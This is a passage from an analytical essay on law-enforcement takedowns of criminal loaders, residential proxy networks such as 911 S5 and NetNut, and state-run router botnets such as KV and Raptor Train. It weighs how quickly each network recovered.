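The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says that the FBI identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. That figure counts the computers in the botnet over about a year, though some reports treat it as the number of machines cleaned. Krebs on Security wrote that the operation removed Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers. Both figures can be right, because an uninstaller can reach only machines that are still infected and that connect while it is being offered.

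Police in several countries seized more than 50 servers, and the Justice Department seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The US attorney Martin Estrada linked Qakbot to 40 ransomware attacks in the previous 18 months that had cost victims more than $58 million. The gang earned fees from the ransomware groups rather than whole ransoms, so the $8.6 million was probably a larger share of its income than a comparison with the $58 million suggests. The department declined to say whether it had arrested or questioned anyone.

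### What Qakbot's operators did next

Qakbot reappeared in less than four months. In December 2023 Microsoft reported a small phishing campaign that targeted the hospitality industry with a new version of the malware. The senders posed as the US Internal Revenue Service.

However, the gang's main activity had changed, according to an indictment the US Justice Department unsealed in May 2025 against its alleged leader, a Russian living in Moscow. Prosecutors allege that he and his partners moved away from a large botnet and began "spam bomb" attacks, in which they flooded a company's employees with unwanted email and then tricked them into granting access to their computers. The indictment describes such attacks as late as January 2025. Prosecutors also asked a court to let the government keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency that investigators had seized from him, including the amount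 seized in 2023.

Qakbot lost nearly all of its bots, and there is little sign that the network grew large again. If the allegations are true, however, the gang was again providing the service its customers paid for, access to company networks, within months. Tricking employees one company at a time takes more labor than sending automated spam, but it requires far less infrastructure that police can seize.

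The defendant lives in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens, so the indictment mainly restricts where he can travel and keep money.

### Operation Endgame

Since May 2024, a coalition of mostly European and North American authorities has repeatedly attacked loaders and related malware in Operation Endgame. Many recent targets are information stealers, which copy passwords and other data from a computer for criminals to sell. The dates, targets and server counts below come mainly from Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* and, for the latest round, Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

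| Round | Main targets | Servers taken down |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee | More than 100 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, TrickBot, WarmCookie | About 300 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 |

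Police targeted the Bumblebee malware in 2024 and again a year later. Eurojust said the second round included successors of malware the authorities had already taken down. Police also targeted Qakbot in that round, 21 months after the FBI had uninstalled it.

DanaBot, a bank-theft program first seen in 2018, was among the targets of the May 2025 disruption. It returned that November with a new version for Windows and new control servers, as Paganini reported in *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (2025). The security company ZeroFox concluded that disrupted groups will very likely reorganize as long as they can make money. The losses it gave for DanaBot are Eurojust's totals for the whole operation, so they don't show DanaBot's share. The comeback shows that somebody still had the code and the will to use it, but not how many computers DanaBot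 now controls, so it doesn't establish a full recovery.

Police could reach all the Emotet and Qakbot bots through the operators' own systems, but StealC has no such shared system. Each customer runs his own servers, so police must find them group by group. According to CyberInsider, ESET found 73 separate groups of StealC servers and 53 for Amadey, a loader often used with it. Police acted against StealC in June 2026 and took down another 102 of its servers in November. The reports describe the second action as a continuation of the first, but don't say whether the servers were new or had been missed in June. Either is plausible because customers run their own servers.

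The coalition also pursues people and money. It arrested four suspects in the first round, one in Armenia and three in Ukraine (Fortune, 2024). Police later used a database seized from SmokeLoader's operator, who sold infections as "Superstar", to trace his customers, and detained or questioned five of them. Some customers had bought access to spy through victims' webcams, others to install ransomware or mine cryptocurrency. Such buyers may be easier to frighten than a loader's operators, and without buyers the operator has no income.

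Seizures have been small compared with the profits. By May 2025 the operation had seized €21.2 million in cryptocurrency. One suspect had earned at least €69 million by renting out infrastructure to ransomware gangs, according to The Brussels Times' *Four arrests in a major global operation against malicious software*. In June 2026 the coalition announced a further €41 million, but it said that authorities had flagged and restricted these assets, which may not mean that they took possession of them.

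### Months of delay or lasting damage

One view of this record is that takedowns stop botnets only for months. Emotet was gone for almost ten months, DanaBot for about six and Qakbot for less than four. Even a delay that short has some value. Police had counted 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet over a period about as long as its absence, so the takedown may have prevented a similar number of infections. But BazarLoader, IcedID and others took some of Emotet's business, and nobody knows how many of its would-be victims they infected instead.

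Counting the brands that disappeared would overstate the success of takedowns, because most of the people behind them moved to other groups. Emotet did become inactive, and Conti, its most important customer, shut down, which fits the other view, that each takedown makes operations more expensive until the brand disappears. But IBM's *Despite Conti shutdown, operators remain active and collaborative in new factions* describes the group behind TrickBot and Conti as a "group of groups" whose members carried on after the Conti name disappeared. That group, which helped to revive Emotet, had also developed BazarLoader, one of the loaders that replaced Emotet in 2021, and Bumblebee, which became a target of Operation Endgame.

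The view that takedowns only delay criminals fits the gangs better, but the botnets alone give some support to the view that takedowns do lasting damage. Emotet took a year to begin serious growth, and Qakbot's operators seem to have abandoned the large botnet that had made them successful. Neither case proves that a takedown alone can permanently stop a loader. Emotet's final decline followed Microsoft's change to Office. A year before the FBI acted against Qakbot, the same change had hurt it too, since it had also used infected documents.

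If recruitment is the weak point, police have more reason to attack the ways malware spreads, and they have begun to do so. SocGholish, a loader linked to the Russian group Evil Corp, infects visitors to hacked websites by offering a fake browser update. During the June 2026 round, police cleaned 14,971 such sites, and in November they cleaned another 681 spreading Gootloader. But Dutch police said in June that login details for 1.4 million websites had leaked. The cleaned sites amount to about 1 percent of that number, and criminals who hold the other passwords can infect new sites until the owners change those passwords.

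## 911 S5 and the residential proxy trade

Residential proxy services sell only the use of a home's internet address, whereas the operators of Emotet and Qakbot sold access to the infected computers themselves. Providing an address takes so little computing power that a cheap television box works as well as a new PC.

A customer's traffic passes through the provider's servers and then through a device in somebody's home, called an exit node. The software on that device can be very simple. In Popa, a botnet of television boxes, it registered the box, kept an encrypted connection open and carried traffic on demand, according to Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026).

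Renting many home connections at once lets a customer spread out activity that would look suspicious from a single address. In May 2026 someone copied large amounts of material from websites hosted by the security firm Qurium, using requests spread evenly across more than 1.4 million addresses. Even ten pages per address would total 14 million pages, and no single visitor would stand out. Intruders use the same method for password spraying, trying a few common passwords on many accounts.

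A criminal who hides behind a residential proxy depends on the provider, whose servers link customers to the homes. The provider is the weak point because police may be able to find it.

### 911 S5

American prosecutors say that YunHe Wang, a Chinese national, ran such a business. The U.S. Justice Department's *United States of America v. Yunhe Wang* (2023) says development began as early as 2011. Prosecutors allege that he and others infected millions of home Windows computers from 2014 to July 2022. The department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* names two of the free VPN programs that carried the malware, MaskVPN and DewVPN. Wang also allegedly used pay-per-install services, which bundled the malware with other downloads, including pirated software.

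The computers were in nearly 200 countries and used more than 19 million IP addresses. About 3 percent of those addresses (613,841) were in the United States, but some of the most costly frauds relied on appearing to come from there. Investigators estimated that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came from 911 S5 addresses during the pandemic. The confirmed loss was more than $5.9 billion. They also linked more than 47,000 disaster loan applications to the service.

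Prosecutors say Wang received about $99 million from 2018 to July 2022, less than 2 percent of the $5.9 billion lost to fraudulent unemployment claims alone. Home IP addresses were apparently a minor expense for the people committing the fraud. Some of the claims might have succeeded without the proxies, however, so the $5.9 billion doesn't measure how much the proxies added to the losses.

A home IP address also doesn't defeat every check. Investigators first focused on 911 S5 because criminals in Ghana and the United States had used it to order goods with stolen cards from an online store for the American military. They placed about 2,525 orders worth $5.5 million. Card-fraud systems and investigators stopped most of them, so the loss was about $254,000.

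911 S5 closed in July 2022, 22 months before police publicly moved against it and arrested Wang. That was long enough for its customers to find other suppliers. Wang later tried to rebuild the service under a new name, which the Justice Department gives as Clourouter.io.

Police in the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany took part in the May 2024 operation. They seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers belonging to the old service and its successor. The Justice Department said the seizures ended the new service and closed the backdoors on victims' computers. The US Treasury sanctioned Wang, two associates and three companies.

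The authorities seized roughly $30 million in assets and identified another $30 million that they could seek to confiscate. Together that is about 60 percent of Wang's alleged income, a far larger share than police usually recover from the operators of loaders. He had put his earnings into things that are hard to hide or move, including a Ferrari and 21 properties in five countries.

Wang had bought citizenship of St. Kitts and Nevis, but he had a home in Singapore, which can extradite people to the United States. Singapore police arrested him there on May 24, 2024. The Singapore High Court's *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026) records that he did not consent to his surrender to the United States. In February 2025 he asked a magistrate to rule that police had unlawfully seized 12 of the 50 items they took, including bank cards, phones and a laptop. He lost before the magistrate and in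 the High Court, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his case on July 9, 2026.

That ruling settled only the dispute about his property. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's reasons in *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General*, given on August 4, 2026, Wang was still in custody awaiting the hearing on whether to commit him for extradition. More than two years after his arrest, no court had tried the charges, which carry a maximum of 65 years in prison.

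### From free programs to television boxes

Wang allegedly relied on people installing his software. Other operators have since used devices that are already infected when the owner buys them. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), some devices in one such botnet, BadBox 2.0, came with a backdoor installed, some downloaded it from a control server when first switched on, and others got it from apps in unofficial stores. Google put the botnet at more than 10 million devices and sued its operators in a New York federal court in July 2025.

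That month Google worked with two security companies, HUMAN Security and Trend Micro, to disrupt BadBox 2.0. The action also removed most of the domains that controlled Popa, a related botnet. Qurium found that someone registered several dozen replacements immediately afterward. A year later, Popa still had at least two million devices.

Proxy companies get their code into ordinary apps by offering developers a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code that developers can build into a game or video player. Some television boxes come without the proxy code, but their owners have to install an app that contains it before they can watch the advertised pirated films and sports.

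IPIDEA, the Chinese network that Google disrupted in January 2026, used SDKs on a large scale. It advertised more than 6.1 million addresses, according to The Hacker News (2026), and sold them under 13 brand names. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that Google saw more than 550 threat groups using the network in one week that month, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Google took legal action against dozens of IPIDEA's domains and, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, removed hundreds of Android apps that contained the network's code.

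IPIDEA's SDKs also helped recruit devices for BadBox 2.0 and for two botnets used in denial-of-service attacks, Aisuru and Kimwolf, according to Google's analysis, quoted in Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026). Kimwolf's operators rented connections through people's homes and exploited a flaw in IPIDEA's service to reach and infect other devices on the same home networks. After the proxy-tracking company Synthient published this method, dozens of providers blocked it, and Kimwolf broke into smaller pieces, as Krebs reports.

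GreyNoise measured a quick recovery at IPIDEA, which had evidently kept its customers and brand. The recovery seems to have come partly from reselling home connections from other companies' networks.

### NetNut and its owner

Some of IPIDEA's customers went to NetNut, an Israeli service owned by the Nasdaq-listed company Alarum Technologies. Ben Brundage of Synthient said that NetNut became much more popular after the action against IPIDEA, and that the two were similar in size, quality and price per gigabyte, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). If so, customers who switched would have paid about the same as before, which suggests there was no serious shortage. A lasting rise in prices would be better evidence that takedowns reduce supply, but Brundage gave no figures.

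In June 2026 several security firms linked NetNut to the Popa botnet. Qurium found that one of the domains controlling the botnet belonged to Ninjatech, a company founded by Moishi Kramer, NetNut's vice president of research and development. Synthient examined Popa's software and saw it relaying traffic from NetNut's customers.

Kramer replied that Ninjatech had sold the Popa code about five years earlier, that the code was meant to run only after users agreed, and that he could not control what buyers did with it. He said neither he nor NetNut operated the botnet's infrastructure, and that he didn't control the Ninjatech domain.

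Alarum called the researchers' reports "demonstrably inaccurate" and rejected the word "botnet". It said the SDKs let people share bandwidth and didn't compromise their devices. It also said NetNut placed great weight on notice and consent, vetted its customers and monitored for misuse.

Synthient's finding that NetNut traffic passed through Popa devices in 2026 is stronger evidence than Qurium's link to Kramer's company, which an old sale of code could explain. But Synthient's finding alone doesn't show that NetNut ran the botnet, because NetNut could have bought capacity from whoever did. Google went further in July, saying that NetNut added devices to its botnet by distributing SDKs for televisions and streaming boxes.

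The evidence on consent also counts against the company. Dubois, in *The FBI & Google Disrupt NetNut’s Residential Proxy Network*, writes that Popa's apps asked for permission improperly or not at all. He adds that customers could use NetNut without giving a real name. The article is from a trade site that generally defends the legitimate use of proxies.

On July 2, 2026, the FBI and IRS criminal investigators seized NetNut's website, and hundreds of domains behind the network went down. Google disabled accounts NetNut had used to control devices and had Android's built-in protection switch off apps containing NetNut's code. In one week of June, Google had counted 316 groups of attackers using suspected NetNut exit nodes. Alarum, NetNut's parent company, said it took the seizures seriously and would cooperate fully with law enforcement to investigate any misuse.

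The authorities also seized the domain of DiviNetworks, through which internet providers knowingly rented addresses to NetNut. This worried Dubois because it meant that even addresses obtained with the provider's agreement were not safe from seizure.

### How many addresses the NetNut action removed

Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* is the most detailed measurement of a proxy takedown. The company had been sending about two million requests an hour through NetNut and recording the IP addresses they exited from. Before the seizure, it saw about 1.2 million different addresses an hour. The number began to fall within hours of the announcement, and the network was offline about 60 hours later. By July 5, the hourly count had dropped by 99.92 percent.

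Layer3 Intel then took the 33 million addresses it had seen on NetNut in the last 30 days and found 51 percent of them on other proxy networks over the following two weeks. Since home addresses change even without a takedown, it repeated the test as if one had happened on June 4. The table gives the share of addresses that appeared on a rival network within two weeks.

| Last seen on NetNut | After June 4, with no takedown | After the real takedown |
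|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days earlier | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 3–6 days earlier | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| 7–13 days earlier | 49.3% | 46.5% |
| 14–30 days earlier | 37.1% | 35.2% |

At the June rates, about 17.96 million addresses would have reappeared. Layer3 Intel found 16.90 million and concluded that the takedown had removed about 1.06 million from the market. That is about 3 percent of NetNut's addresses in its last month, and less than 2 percent of the 70 million or more that Layer3 Intel sees for rent across all networks at any time.

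In June, while NetNut was running normally, 86 percent of its most recent addresses were already turning up on rival networks. Competitors were already selling access to many of the same homes, so these figures don't show that NetNut's devices moved to its competitors. The drop to 79 percent may reflect rivals that had been getting addresses through NetNut, which would fit Google's view that many popular brands were reselling NetNut's network.

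Layer3 Intel used only one comparison date for its estimate, so some of the smaller differences could be ordinary variation. It also counted addresses rather than devices, which makes the overlap between networks look larger than it is. Two networks can share an address without sharing a device if, for example, a phone has one company's app and a television box in the same home has another's.

That matters for Layer3 Intel's most serious accusation, which is against Bright Data, the largest residential proxy provider. Bright Data says that the owners of the devices in its network have agreed to take part. Layer3 Intel found that 28 percent of the addresses from NetNut's last month were still reachable through Bright Data after the takedown, and argued that the owners' consent could not still hold after so much resale. The overlap is a good reason to ask Bright Data where its devices come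 from, but matching addresses can't show that any particular owner did not agree.

Layer3 Intel also argues that Google chooses its targets to stop people from copying its search results. It points out that Google has begun to challenge visitors from known proxy addresses, and that Bright Data, which Google has not acted against, no longer sends residential traffic to Google's site. The timing gives this argument some support, but several security firms had published evidence against NetNut before the seizure, and the FBI acted too, so the takedown can be explained without Google's commercial interest.

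### XCPE

If a television box contains software from three proxy companies, the other two can still sell access to it after one is shut down. Defenders can do more by attacking whatever installed all three. Google and its partners did this in late October 2026, when they dismantled XCPE, Videostrong's botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes.

Google took down the domains and servers that Videostrong used to control the boxes and load other companies' programs onto them. Google expected this to cut off at least 10 million more devices, because Videostrong's proxy and advertising-fraud affiliates also spread their software in other ways. Rijo (2026), in *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*, attributes this wider effect to the loss of the affiliates' domains. The 10 million is an estimate from the time of the takedown, so it doesn't show how many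 devices stayed offline.

Some of the software on these boxes came from well-known businesses. Google named NetNut and AppSalt (also known as Honeygain), among others. Honeygain belongs to Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company that was relaunched as Source in October 2026 and reportedly valued at $3.6 billion. Oxylabs didn't respond to Krebs's request for comment. Finding a company's code on the boxes doesn't prove that the company knew about the infections. Some bandwidth-sharing apps pay people who install them, so a third party could have put the code on other people's boxes to collect the money.

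Owners could do little about the backdoor. If they uninstalled its main component, the box restored it at the next startup, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). The malware also switched off the Android feature that checks apps for threats. It could do much more than relay traffic, and Google saw its operators taking live screenshots and stealing account information.

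Videostrong's boxes passed Google's certification tests because they loaded the malicious code only after the customer first switched them on. Google has since changed its review process and banned the company from building certified Android devices. But as of November 8, Google had not published instructions for removing the backdoor from boxes already sold, according to *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026).

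### Whether shops are harder to stop than email

Infected boxes probably stay in a botnet longer than infected computers do. If each box lasts four years and nobody cleans it, the botnet loses about 0.07 percent of its bots a day, and selling 890 new infected boxes a day would keep it at 1.3 million. At the loss rate of 1.2 percent a day estimated for GameOver Zeus, the operator would need 15,600 new infections a day to maintain that number.

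But the low loss rate also makes the botnet slow to rebuild. If defenders permanently cut off every existing box and sales continued at 890 a day, the botnet would take about 1,010 days to regain half its former size, compared with 57 days at the GameOver Zeus rate. To rebuild faster, a manufacturer would have to find more buyers, whereas an email gang can send more spam. This may be one reason why proxy operators who lose their devices rent from competitors.

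Police could make Emotet and Qakbot delete themselves, but a backdoor built into a television box's firmware may come back after deletion. Many boxes run unofficial versions of Android, which Google's built-in protection doesn't cover. Unless someone finds a way to repair the boxes remotely, the surest remedy is for millions of people to throw away working ones.

Legal companies are in some ways easier targets than gangs because they have offices, bank accounts and websites in their own names, and a listed company must answer to shareholders. NetNut's network disappeared within three days of the seizures. But legal companies can also defend themselves in ways gangs can't. Alarum said its users had agreed to take part, and it reserved the right to sue over damaging reports. Popa had been running for about four years by the time the FBI acted.

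A proxy network that sells through legal companies is therefore easy to shut down by the standards of this trade, but its devices are hard to remove from the market. Emotet's operators needed a friendly gang's help to return, whereas a proxy company can buy replacement capacity from a competitor in an ordinary business deal.

The best place to intervene may be the sale of the boxes, just as Microsoft's change to Office did more lasting harm to Emotet than removing its bots did. However, no single company controls television boxes the way Microsoft controls Office. Google can refuse to certify a manufacturer, but anyone can build a box on the open-source version of Android without Google's approval. Online retailers could remove infected models, but the boxes are sold under thousands of brand names and model numbers. Many buyers also want the boxes for their pirated channels, which still work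 while the box relays strangers' traffic.

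## State-run botnets of routers and other edge devices

Governments also send their hackers' traffic through strangers' home routers. A state hacker works on his own government's territory with little fear of arrest, so he already has most of what a physical haven offers. He uses the routers to hide where he is connecting from. A power company in Texas may notice a login from a data center in Beijing, but going through a hijacked router in Houston makes the login look local.

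Edge devices are the equipment at the border between a local network and the internet. Attackers target routers most often, but also firewalls, security cameras and network storage drives.

### Why states use other people's routers

In the National Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), agencies from ten countries described how hackers linked to China route their traffic through hijacked devices. The British center believes most hacking groups linked to China now use such networks instead of acquiring their own servers one by one. A hacker typically connects to an entry point, often a rented server. His traffic then passes through several hijacked devices and leaves from one in the same region as the target, so it looks like a local broadband customer's.

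These networks are cheap, and they make it hard to prove who carried out an attack. Several groups may share one network, and some networks carry legitimate customers' browsing too, so tracing an attack to a router doesn't identify the person behind it. Lists of blocked addresses also go out of date quickly, because devices constantly join and leave.

A router suits this work better than a home computer because it runs day and night, has no antivirus program, and its owner rarely looks at it unless the internet stops working.

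Russian military intelligence, the GRU, built large networks of this kind years ago. In May 2018 the FBI seized a domain name that helped control VPNFilter, malware on at least 500,000 routers and storage drives. Most of VPNFilter disappeared when a device restarted, but a small part survived and downloaded the rest again. The FBI asked owners to restart their routers because the surviving part would then contact the seized domain and reveal which devices were still infected.

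British and American agencies later concluded that the GRU had replaced VPNFilter with Cyclops Blink, which was in use by June 2019, about 13 months after the seizure. In Cyclops Blink, a smaller set of hijacked devices controlled thousands of ordinary bots. In March 2022, the FBI copied the malware from the control devices and then removed it (Justice Department, 2022). This cut the GRU off from the bots, but the owners still had to clean their devices and fix the vulnerability that had let the malware in.

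### The KV botnet

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, broke into communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States. The FBI believes the group was preparing to damage them in a conflict. The group hid its hacking by using the KV botnet, which included hundreds of American home and small-office routers. Nearly all were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

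In December 2023, with a court's approval, the FBI deleted the malware from these routers and blocked their contact with the devices that controlled them. The Justice Department announced the operation on January 31, 2024.

The operators had noticed it long before then. *KV-botnet*, by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, dates the first warrant to December 6 and describes a burst of activity that began two days later. The operators worked for eight hours without a break on December 8, about ten hours the next day, and one hour on December 11. In that time their server contacted 3,045 devices, including 2,158 NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all the ProSAFE firewalls then on the internet. Lumen puts the reinfection rate at 21 percent, because 630 of the devices had contact with the server on more than one day that month.

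Some of this may not have been a response to the FBI. On December 5, the day before the warrant, the operators brought a backup server into use and attacked about 171 ProSAFE addresses, so they may already have been planning to move the botnet.

Lumen began discarding traffic to the operators' servers on December 12 and to their backup server in early January. Black Lotus Labs saw no new control servers that month and judged the main part of the botnet inert.

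### Whether KV came back

In November 2024 another security company, SecurityScorecard, reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding the botnet on old Cisco and Netgear routers. But *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, published by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs in June 2026, still described the botnet's main part as largely defunct.

The two companies may have been describing different parts of the same operation. KV had a sister network that Lumen calls JDY, whose bots scanned the internet for targets while the main network carried the hackers' traffic. SecurityScorecard identified the network it saw by a digital certificate bearing the name "JDYFJ". If that network was JDY, only the scanning part of the operation came back.

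In June 2026, JDY had just over 1,500 bots, about as many as before the takedown. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) cites the fact that JDY has more than doubled since the takedown as evidence of resilience, but that growth is measured from its lowest point, about 650 bots in January 2024. The FBI may not have caused the fall to 650. Black Lotus Labs thinks the operators neglected JDY while they tried to save KV, but Lumen had also blocked JDY's servers on December 13.

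The new JDY is harder to get rid of than the old one. It used to consist entirely of two Cisco models and now includes devices from at least seven manufacturers. Most of the addresses it scans belong to the US military and associated organizations. When a new flaw in Fortinet's security equipment became public, JDY immediately scanned for more of that equipment, presumably so that someone could break in before the owners installed the fix.

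### Restarts and unsupported routers

The KV malware existed only in a router's working memory, so restarting the router removed it. But the flaw that let the malware in was in the firmware, the basic software that a router keeps in permanent storage and loads each time it starts. The flaw therefore remained after a restart, and anyone who scanned the router again could reinfect it.

The Justice Department warned that restarting a router would also undo the changes the FBI had made to keep KV out, leaving the router open to reinfection unless its owner took similar precautions.

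| What the owner does | Malware in working memory | Malware in permanent storage | The original hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts the device | Gone | Remains | Remains |
| Resets it to factory settings | Gone | Usually gone | Remains, and a default password may return |
| Installs new firmware | Gone | Usually gone | Closed, if the maker has fixed it |
| Replaces the device | Gone | Gone | Gone, if the new device is secure |

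An owner can install new firmware only if the manufacturer still produces it. Once a model reaches "end of life", its maker stops fixing flaws, including any that researchers or hackers discover later. The router may keep working well for years, so owners have no obvious reason to replace it, and many probably don't know that support has ended.

A small botnet can run on malware that vanishes at every restart, because its operator has few lost bots to replace. If owners restart their routers every 60 days on average, an operator with 100 bots loses fewer than two a day and must infect the same number to keep the botnet the same size. KV gained just over 100 bots in an average month, and its operators attacked thousands of devices in one weekend in December 2023. At the same rate of restarts, a botnet of 260,000 would need more than 4,300 new infections a day, which is only practical with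 an automated system.

But the supply of any one unsupported model is limited. Only 6,613 ProSAFE firewalls were on the internet when KV's operators targeted them, and that number will fall as owners throw them away. To keep a botnet going, operators have to keep learning to attack new models, as JDY's operators did.

### The Ubiquiti routers

Two weeks after the KV announcement, the Justice Department announced an operation against GRU Unit 26165, a hacking group better known as APT28 or Fancy Bear. The unit had used a network of Ubiquiti routers to hide its attempts to steal passwords from governments, armies and companies.

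Criminals had first built this botnet by installing malware called Moobot on routers whose owners had never changed the publicly known default administrator password. The GRU then used Moobot to add its own programs, so it didn't have to find and infect the routers itself. An investigator who found Moobot on a router might reasonably have blamed ordinary criminals.

In January 2024, again with a court's approval, the FBI used Moobot itself to copy and delete the stolen data and malicious files. It also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management, and temporarily collected routing information that would reveal any GRU attempt to interfere. It did not collect the contents of anyone's traffic. The Justice Department described the network as hundreds of routers, while the FBI's Boston office reported cleaning more than a thousand in the United States and elsewhere.

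An owner could undo the new firewall rules through the router's settings page or with a factory reset. A factory reset also restored the default password, which left the router as vulnerable as before unless the owner set a new one.

The same GRU unit was soon using other routers, and may have been using them all along. In April 2026 the Justice Department said that since at least 2024 the unit had stolen login details for thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide. It changed the settings on many of them so that requests to look up website addresses went to GRU servers. For selected targets, those servers returned the address of a fake site, such as a copy of Microsoft's Outlook email service, which let the GRU collect passwords and messages.

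The FBI sent commands that restored the proper settings on the network's American routers, which were in more than 23 states, and blocked the GRU from regaining access. Owners, internet providers and other governments had to clean the routers in other countries.

### Raptor Train

Raptor Train, a botnet of routers, cameras, video recorders and storage drives, was far larger than KV or the Ubiquiti network. Black Lotus Labs discovered it in 2023, and American officials tied it to Flax Typhoon, a Chinese group that had spied on government agencies, universities and companies, especially in Taiwan.

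According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*, Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, built and controlled the botnet. Its customers could log in to an online application, choose infected devices and select attacks from a menu.

As with criminal botnets, the published figures for size count different things. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs (2024) reported a peak of more than 60,000 active devices in June 2023 and more than 200,000 over the botnet's life. The FBI's *People’s Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024) gives more than 260,000 devices as of June 2024. The operators' database had 1.2 million records, including devices they had already lost.

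About 126,000 of the 260,000 devices were in the United States, and 2,600 were in China. Some of the botnet's devices had lost their makers' support as early as 2016, but the FBI thought many others were probably still supported. For those, a fix may well have existed that the owners had not installed.

In September 2024 the FBI, acting under court orders, took over the operators' servers and used them to send the malware a command that disabled it. The operators tried to move their bots to new servers and flooded the FBI's equipment with traffic. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau and its partners withstood the attack and found the new servers "in a matter of hours", according to Help Net Security's *FBI forced Flax Typhoon to abandon its botnet* (2024). The operators then destroyed the new servers and gave up the botnet.

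Wray thought Raptor Train's operators gave up because they realized they were facing the FBI. They may also have seen that the network could no longer hide anyone, since investigators were watching both its old and new servers. No public report has described the botnet's return. The European Union later sanctioned Integrity Technology Group over attacks that compromised more than 65,000 devices in six member states, according to Help Net Security's *Compromised everyday devices power Chinese cyber espionage operations* (2026).

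### Suppliers of cover in 2025 and 2026

Chinese state hackers kept using hijacked routers after they lost the KV and Raptor Train botnets. In August 2025 the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* warned that they were altering routers to keep long-term access to networks. Their targets included the large backbone routers of telecommunications companies, which a spy can use to monitor traffic as well as to hide the source of an attack.

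A year later the FBI seized three internet domains that supported two tools belonging to a group called QTFY, according to Defense One's *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (2026). American authorities say the group works through a private company in Nanjing. One tool, QScan, searched for vulnerable devices and infected them, and the other, QTRouter, sent hackers' traffic through such devices. Chinese intelligence and the Chinese military were the main customers, and their targets included the Federal Reserve, NASA and the US Senate.

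Both tools stopped working because their programmers had written the seized domains into the software, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*. Most of the criminal botnets that Nadji and colleagues tested in 2013 had a similar weakness, so government funding had evidently not given these tools a better backup.

Lumen's Black Lotus Labs reports in *The infrastructure quartermaster* that QTFY also avoided some of the work of hijacking devices by buying subscriptions to Fastlink, a commercial proxy service of the kind people in China use to get around censorship. Traffic from QTFY's customers then left from the same servers as traffic from thousands of people streaming videos. Such a group can replace a lost connection by buying another subscription, as long as the proxy company stays in business and keeps selling to it.

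### What the accused governments say

China denies running these networks. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing. But ransomware gangs reveal themselves to demand payment, while Volt Typhoon's intruders stayed hidden and asked for nothing. The Chinese embassy in Washington said the United States had jumped to its conclusion in the Flax Typhoon case without valid evidence. Russia has also long denied that its agencies hack other countries.

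The American evidence is strongest against Integrity Technology Group. The online application for controlling Raptor Train carried one of the company's brand names, KRLab. The operators also managed the botnet from Beijing internet addresses that Flax Typhoon had used in break-ins. These details link the company to the hacking, but the evidence about who in the Chinese government ordered the work is less direct. No court has tested the accusations at trial.

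### Whether states recover faster than criminals

The state networks have been slower to recover than Emotet, Qakbot and IPIDEA, which were all operating again within ten months. The GRU took about a year to replace VPNFilter. JDY was back to its old size by June 2026, two and a half years after the action against KV, although it may have reached that size much earlier. Neither KV's main network nor Raptor Train has visibly returned.

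The operators were skilled and determined, since those behind KV were attacking devices again within days. But they had less reason than a criminal to restore the same network. A loader gang that stays offline loses customers to competitors, while a spy agency loses no income. Once defenders know how to recognize a network, it also no longer hides the agency's activity well, so it makes more sense to abandon it and use another.

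States seem to have other networks ready. The National Cyber Security Centre says Chinese groups use many and regularly set up new ones. The GRU's attacks on TP-Link routers began in 2024 at the latest, so they either overlapped with the Ubiquiti network or followed it within a year. A replacement can also be small. KV hid one of China's most important hacking campaigns behind a few hundred routers, while a gang that sells infected computers needs a steady supply of thousands.

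Immunity from arrest also helps, because the programmers can start again after a takedown, but some criminal gangs have it too because they live in countries that won't extradite them. Money gives a state a clearer advantage, since it can pay several contractors at once and doesn't need any of their networks to make a profit. A takedown may therefore destroy a state's botnet more permanently than a criminal's while interrupting the state's work for less time.

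Nobody outside these governments can measure that interruption, because researchers can count only the networks they have found. KV had been active for about 22 months before the FBI acted, and Raptor Train for more than four years. A replacement that either group set up in 2024 could still be running unnoticed.

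## Conficker: infections that outlast their operators

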